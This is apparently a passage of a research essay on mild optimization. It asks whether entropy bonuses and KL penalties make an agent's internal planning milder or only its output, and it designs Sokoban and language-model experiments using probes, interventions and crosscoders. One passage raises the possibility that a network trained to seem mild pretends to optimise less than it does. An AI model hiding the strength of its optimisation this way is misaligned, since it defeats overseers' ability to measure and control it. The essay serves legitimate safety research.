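Jeremy Gillen gave a more hopeful argument in a January 2023 essay listed on the forum index *Mild Optimization*. Gillen suggests setting a quantilizer's q based on evidence about how reliable the utility estimates are, so that the agent optimises less in unfamiliar territory. In a toy example with 40 policies, better information lowered q from 0.63 to 0.02. Unlike an ordinary quantilizer, one using this rule can exclude the top-ranked policies when their utility estimates are very noisy.

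Gillen also argues that training objectives that push a learned planner towards this behaviour are easy to write. One such objective rewards high estimated value and penalises KL divergence from the base, and the best policy under it is exactly the mild one. A planner could apply the same rule while it builds a plan, for example by working back from the goal and choosing each intermediate step mildly.

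One reader replied that the method still favours policies whose value is overestimated. The answer was that it does so only slightly, and that the effect should not grow as the estimates improve and the agent optimises harder. A second reader distinguished using an estimate of value to help make a plan from searching for the plan with the highest estimate. Only the search seeks out errors in the estimate, and a mild draw at the end doesn't show which of the two the planner is doing.

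The training objective can't show whether the planning is mild either, because it depends only on the output distribution. Gillen partly accepts this and warns that a network trained this way could pretend to optimise less strongly than it does.

Perhaps training rarely produces a strong internal search. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022) responds to an older argument that training favours compact solutions, and that a search with a simple goal is more compact than a long list of rules. The essay objects that short programs appeal mainly to human programmers, who usually care more about their own time than the computer's. A network can do only a fixed amount of computation, about 50 sequential steps in the essay's example, so comparing candidates leaves less computation for better rules of thumb.

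The essay makes an exception for tasks with few shortcuts, such as random mazes. This fits the evidence from Sokoban, where each level is different and networks form and compare routes. The essay's budget also covers only a single pass through the network. A model that writes out thousands of tokens of reasoning has far more steps in which to search, although a random draw comes between them. Even if the essay is right, it gives no reason to expect randomness at the output to reduce search, because its argument applies equally to networks that always choose greedily.

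Part of the disagreement in the replies is about what "search" means. The essay counts a process as search only if it evaluates many candidates before choosing. The researcher John Wentworth, who disagrees with the essay, uses the word for any general method that takes in a problem and returns a good solution. People solving hard problems are a standard example of search in Wentworth's sense, but they hardly search in the essay's sense because they might evaluate only a few dozen options directly.

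### What should a guarantee cover?

Evidence could settle several of these disputes. Researchers can look for search inside networks, measure how often reward models make very large errors, and check whether an imitator gives too much probability to things people never do. They can also test whether a network trained to be mild stays mild in unusual situations, although the rarest ones will be hard to test.

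Evidence won't settle whether a mild output is enough. Suppose a thorough planner ranks the actions and a perfect sampler draws from the top 1%. Taylor and Arbital's writers could agree on every fact about this system, including that it causes a disaster at most once in 10,000 draws. They could still disagree about whether the guarantee should also cover the same network with a different sampler, or the programs the network writes.

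The answer depends partly on who controls the system. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep the sampler fixed and check that it works. If the company publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can switch to greedy choice, so any protection has to come from the network itself.

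## What experiment would show that mildness has reached the planning?

The best test would be to train many otherwise identical agents with different amounts of randomness, then remove it and measure their planning. If the more random agents still look as far ahead and weigh as many options as the others, only their output is mild. No published study appears to have done this, though researchers have already used most parts of the design separately.

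### Two kinds of randomness in Sokoban

Sokoban is a good place to start because Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. have already read and changed plans inside networks that play it. Bush et al. leave the effect of different training conditions on planning to future work.

Every agent would have the same network and train on the same levels for 250 million steps. Some would train with an entropy bonus weighted at 0, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1. Others would keep the bonus at 0.01 while the game replaced 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of their moves with random ones. At 10%, an agent gets through a typical 30-step level without a replaced move only 4% of the time. An agent can satisfy the bonus by acting randomly where it does no harm, but it can't choose which moves the game replaces.

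Many training programs apply the bonus only to the spread of the current choice. The soft Bellman equation also counts the spread of future choices, so it rewards an agent for steering towards positions with many good moves. This form is the better test of the theory, but a large weight can make acting at random more rewarding than solving the level. At a weight of 0.1, choosing uniformly at random among five actions earns 0.16 per step, or about 19 over a 120-step episode, while solving the level earns 14 before step penalties and discounting.

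The experiment would train ten agents per setting, each from different starting weights, for 90 in all. Testing one agent on thousands of levels can't replace this, because it would measure that agent precisely but reveal little about the setting. Ma and Rui similarly treat each pair of poems, not each sampled line, as an independent observation. A comparison of two settings would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.3 times the standard deviation between identically trained agents. Detecting smaller effects would require more agents or a clear trend across all the settings.

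Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin carried out roughly half of this design in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They trained ten agents at each of five bonus levels to control two chaotic systems, then compared the size of the networks' weights. In one system, the weights tended to shrink as the bonus grew. In the other, they shrank and then grew again at the strongest bonus, so an experiment with only a low and a high setting could have missed the effect. The networks were small, and the study did not measure planning.

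### Equal training and equal score

After 250 million steps, the agents with the most randomness may be worse at the game. A second comparison would therefore use the first saved copy of each agent that solves, say, 90% of the test levels. All agents should take this test with greedy choice and no noise, because otherwise two agents with the same plans could get different scores.

Comparing agents with equal scores has its own problem, since it may pair a fully trained noisy agent with a half-trained quiet one. Taufeeque and colleagues found that most of the gain from extra thinking time appeared in the first 70 million training steps. Much later in training, that gain levelled off on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. A difference in planning that appears in both comparisons is much harder to explain away.

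Each saved copy also needs new probes. Bush and colleagues retrained theirs at every stage because the probes predict the agent's future actions, which change as it learns.

### Measuring the plan

Researchers can estimate how far ahead an agent plans by testing how early probes can predict its pushes. But if the agent moves at random, even a perfect planner can't predict its whole future. They can measure this limit by saving the game and playing on from the same point many times. If the most common push follows in only 80% of the reruns, no probe can be right more than 80% of the time at that point, and one that reaches 78% is close to the limit.

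Specially built levels would test this without probes. In each level, a tempting first push fails only because of a conflict several pushes later. The longest delay at which the agent still avoids the trap shows how far it looks ahead.

A researcher could count alternatives by using levels with two equally good routes and recording how long both stay active. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed, one route soon shut the other off. They read the routes from individual channels, and the same method would work here once researchers had identified the channels in each new network. The ratio that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use to measure unused paths is less suitable because it depends on helper networks that compress the activations, and they limit their claims to comparisons within one setting.

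The gain from thinking time is ambiguous on its own, because an agent that has already finished its plan and an agent that can't plan both gain nothing from waiting. Researchers should use hard levels and check whether the decoded plan improves during the wait.

Interventions show whether the agent uses its plan. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the activations until a probe gave a different answer, then counted how often the agent's behaviour changed to match:

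| What the probe predicts | Probe's F1 score | Changes the agent followed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction a box will move from a square | 86% | 49% |
| Direction the agent will move from a square | 72% | 7% |
| Which box comes next | 74% | 6% |
| Which target comes next | 54% | 5% |

The agent hardly responded to three of the four probes, even though two of those three were fairly accurate. Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the current square, so the rest of the plan may have contradicted the change. The success rate for boxes rises to 82.5% if success in any of the three alternative directions counts, excluding directions that immediately trap the box.

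### Taking the randomness away

The most direct test of an output that is only superficially mild is to replace the random draw with greedy choice. The share of the lost performance that returns is

recovery = (greedy score − sampled score) / (baseline score − sampled score)

where the baseline is the score of an agent trained with little randomness. Suppose the baseline agent solves 97% of levels and an agent trained with a strong bonus solves 60% when it draws its moves. If greedy choice raises this to 95%, the recovery is 95%. If it raises it to only 65%, the recovery is 14%. For agents trained with action noise, the researcher would turn the noise off as well and record the length of their routes, since they may solve the level but still take a safe detour.

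A low recovery doesn't prove there is less planning, because the plan may be intact while the output layers, which turn it into moves, have adapted to random play. The next step is to retrain only the output layers for about 5 million steps, without a bonus or noise. If the score recovers, the planning was probably intact before the retraining.

If the score recovers only when the whole network retrains, the planning may have survived in a weak form or been relearned. To help tell which, a young agent that hasn't yet learned to plan should get the same retraining. Plans took much of the first 50 million steps to form in Bush and colleagues' agent, so 5 million steps should be too few to learn them from scratch.

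### What each hypothesis predicts

Compared with agents trained with little randomness, the more random agents should show these patterns:

| Measurement | Only the output is milder | The plan is different | There is less planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far ahead the plan reaches | Same | Same or further | Less far |
| Alternatives represented | Same | Same or more, for longer | Fewer |
| Gain from thinking time | Same | Same or larger | Smaller |
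| Changing the plan changes behaviour | As often | As often, except towards risky routes | Less often |
| Greedy choice without noise | Score returns | Score returns, detours remain | Score stays low |
| Retraining the output layers | Little left to recover | Detours mostly remain | Score stays low |

A real agent may not fit into one column. For example, it could look fewer steps ahead but compare more routes. An agent that commits late, like Kappen's noisy particle, could also seem to lack foresight unless researchers probe for both routes. Researchers should decide before training how large a change would count in each row, so that they don't choose an interpretation after seeing the results.

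### Broken agents, different experience and misleading probes

A strong bonus can break a network instead of making it mild. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a language model wrote coherent solutions before training with strong entropy regularisation and largely meaningless text afterwards. A broken network rarely carries out an extreme plan, so it could pass for a mild one. The experiment should therefore check that agents can still solve easy levels that take only a few pushes. It would also help to train some quiet agents with smaller networks, so that they are as weak as the agents trained with a strong bonus. If their planning drops just as much, weakness explains the drop better than randomness does.

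Agents that act more randomly also visit different positions, so they learn from different experience. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues reduced their bonus to zero over the first quarter of training, after which all the agents had the same objective. The agents still differed at the end of training, so early randomness can have lasting effects.

A Sokoban experiment could compare this schedule with one that adds the bonus only late, to copies of a trained agent. If the early bonus alone produces the whole effect, different experience is the likely cause. If the late bonus produces the whole effect, it has changed planning that the agent had already learned.

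The scale of the logits can distort intervention results. Suppose an intervention reverses the logit gap between two moves, from 4 to −4 in one agent and from 1 to −1 in another. The probability of the new move rises from 2% to 98% in the first agent and from 27% to 73% in the second. The first effect looks much larger, though both agents switched moves. The difference could come entirely from a mechanism late in the network that adjusts confidence, like the entropy neurons in language models. Measuring interventions under greedy choice avoids this problem.

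A flexible probe can also memorise the right answers instead of finding them in the network. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task, in which the same kind of probe learns labels that are random but consistent. In Sokoban, each combination of a square's position and contents could get a fixed random direction. These directions are useless to the agent, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. The difference between a probe's accuracy on the real and random labels is therefore a fairer measure of what the network represents than accuracy on the real labels alone. Bush and colleagues' single-square probes have only 160 parameters, which leaves little room for memorising.

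A probe can pass this check and still read information that the network doesn't use, as in Hanna and Ameisen's animal stories. They add that these stories required little preparation, since a phrase like "a small, curious" could introduce almost any animal.

Intervention tests need their own control. When Hanna and Ameisen repeated their interventions on the choice between "a" and "an" using randomly chosen features, multiplying those features did not improve the model's choices.

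### If the agents plan equally well

If the experiment finds no difference in planning, the randomness may not have affected the pushes that an agent can't undo, so researchers should measure entropy at those moves separately. Poor planning may also hurt performance in Sokoban so much that training preserves planning at any noise level where an agent can still learn the game.

Even a convincing result would have a margin of error, such as a change of no more than five steps in how far the agent looks ahead. It would also be weak evidence about language models, which are far larger and learn mostly from text.

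Finding less planning wouldn't show that an agent is mild either, because an agent with poor foresight may still pursue its goal as hard as it can. A standard Sokoban level also gives the agent no extreme outcome to avoid, but a modified game could include optional boxes, each harder to reach and worth less than the last. A mild agent would leave some of them alone. If its activations still contained complete routes for the boxes it never pushed, its behaviour would be milder than its planning.

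### The same test for language models

For language models, researchers could train several copies of one base model on the same prompts and rewards but with different KL penalties. Each penalty would need several runs. A strong penalty limits how much reward a model can earn, so researchers should compare the copies at equal reward as well as after equal training.

Rhyming couplets would suit this experiment, particularly with Gemma-3-27B, where the rhyme information at the line break controls the ending. In each copy, researchers would replace that information and check whether the last word changes and whether the words before it change to fit. Some of those earlier words would vary between random draws anyway. Hanna and Ameisen accounted for this by comparing their interventions with ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1. Changing the rhyme features altered the line no more than sampling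 did in their two smallest models, but altered it more in the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

Other changes may be harder to anticipate. Model diffing, the comparison of two models' internal representations, can look for differences without a list of things to test. A common tool is the crosscoder, a helper network that describes both models' activations with one shared set of features. Each feature has a separate output vector for each model, and the lengths of these vectors show how far it belongs to the fine-tuned one:

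share = tuned length / (base length + tuned length)

A share of 0.5 means that both models have the feature about equally, and a share near 1 means that it exists almost only in the fine-tuned model.

In the nearest existing study, *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues trained two copies of the same base model on 47,000 mathematics problems, one with reinforcement learning and the other on a stronger model's worked solutions. Using a crosscoder covering the base model and both copies, they found far fewer new features in the copy trained with reinforcement learning.

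They then looked at questions outside mathematics that the trained copy answered correctly and the base model did not. In a model with 4 billion parameters, 50 features were consistently more active in the trained copy on these questions. Setting those features to zero made the trained copy fail on 14% to 46% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Amplifying them in the base model let it answer 21% to 38% of the questions correctly.

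The second result is weaker than it looks. On one benchmark with four options per question, the change led the base model to correct 36% of its wrong answers. Switching at random to one of the other three options would have corrected 33%. A comparison with randomly chosen features would show how much of the gain is due to the particular features that were changed.

Shi and colleagues set both the KL penalty and the entropy bonus to zero, so their results show the effects of reinforcement learning but not of a penalty. Repeating the study with several KL penalties would fill much of this gap, although the features they studied relate to correct answers rather than planning.

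Crosscoders may struggle with copies that differ only slightly. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) report in *Delta-Crosscoder* that standard versions have trouble when fine-tuning changes only a narrow behaviour. Their version prioritises directions that differ between the models, and it found features that caused the trained behaviour in 10 test cases. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) instead reserves some features for each model and others for both. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) evaluated 48 variants to look for the effect of reinforcement learning on tool use.

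A search for new features could still miss the effect of a KL penalty. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) cites earlier evidence that fine-tuning mainly adjusts abilities a model already has. A penalty might therefore change how strongly existing planning features act without creating or removing any.

Crosscoders can also give very different results when trained twice on the same data. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained them on two identical copies of a model's activations, varying only the random starting point. Fewer than 3% of the 50 most important features matched between runs. Over 90% matched when the method separately handled the direction in which the activations vary most.

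This casts some doubt on another of Shi and colleagues' findings, that the most distinctive features keep changing during reinforcement learning. They trained a separate crosscoder for each stage, so part of the change could come from the crosscoders. But the same method found stable features in the copy trained on worked solutions, so the crosscoders may not explain all of the change.

A study of KL penalties should therefore train one crosscoder on all the copies and repeat the training from several starting points. It should include copies trained with the same penalty, to show how much they differ by chance. It also needs a minimum standard of accuracy for the crosscoder. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), for example, accepts a crosscoder only if it explains more than 75% of the variation in both models' activations with no more than 250 active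 features.

Even with a reliable list of changed features, researchers would still need interventions like the one on couplets to find out whether planning had changed. A strong KL penalty keeps a model close to the base model, so the two will probably share more features whether or not the model plans less.
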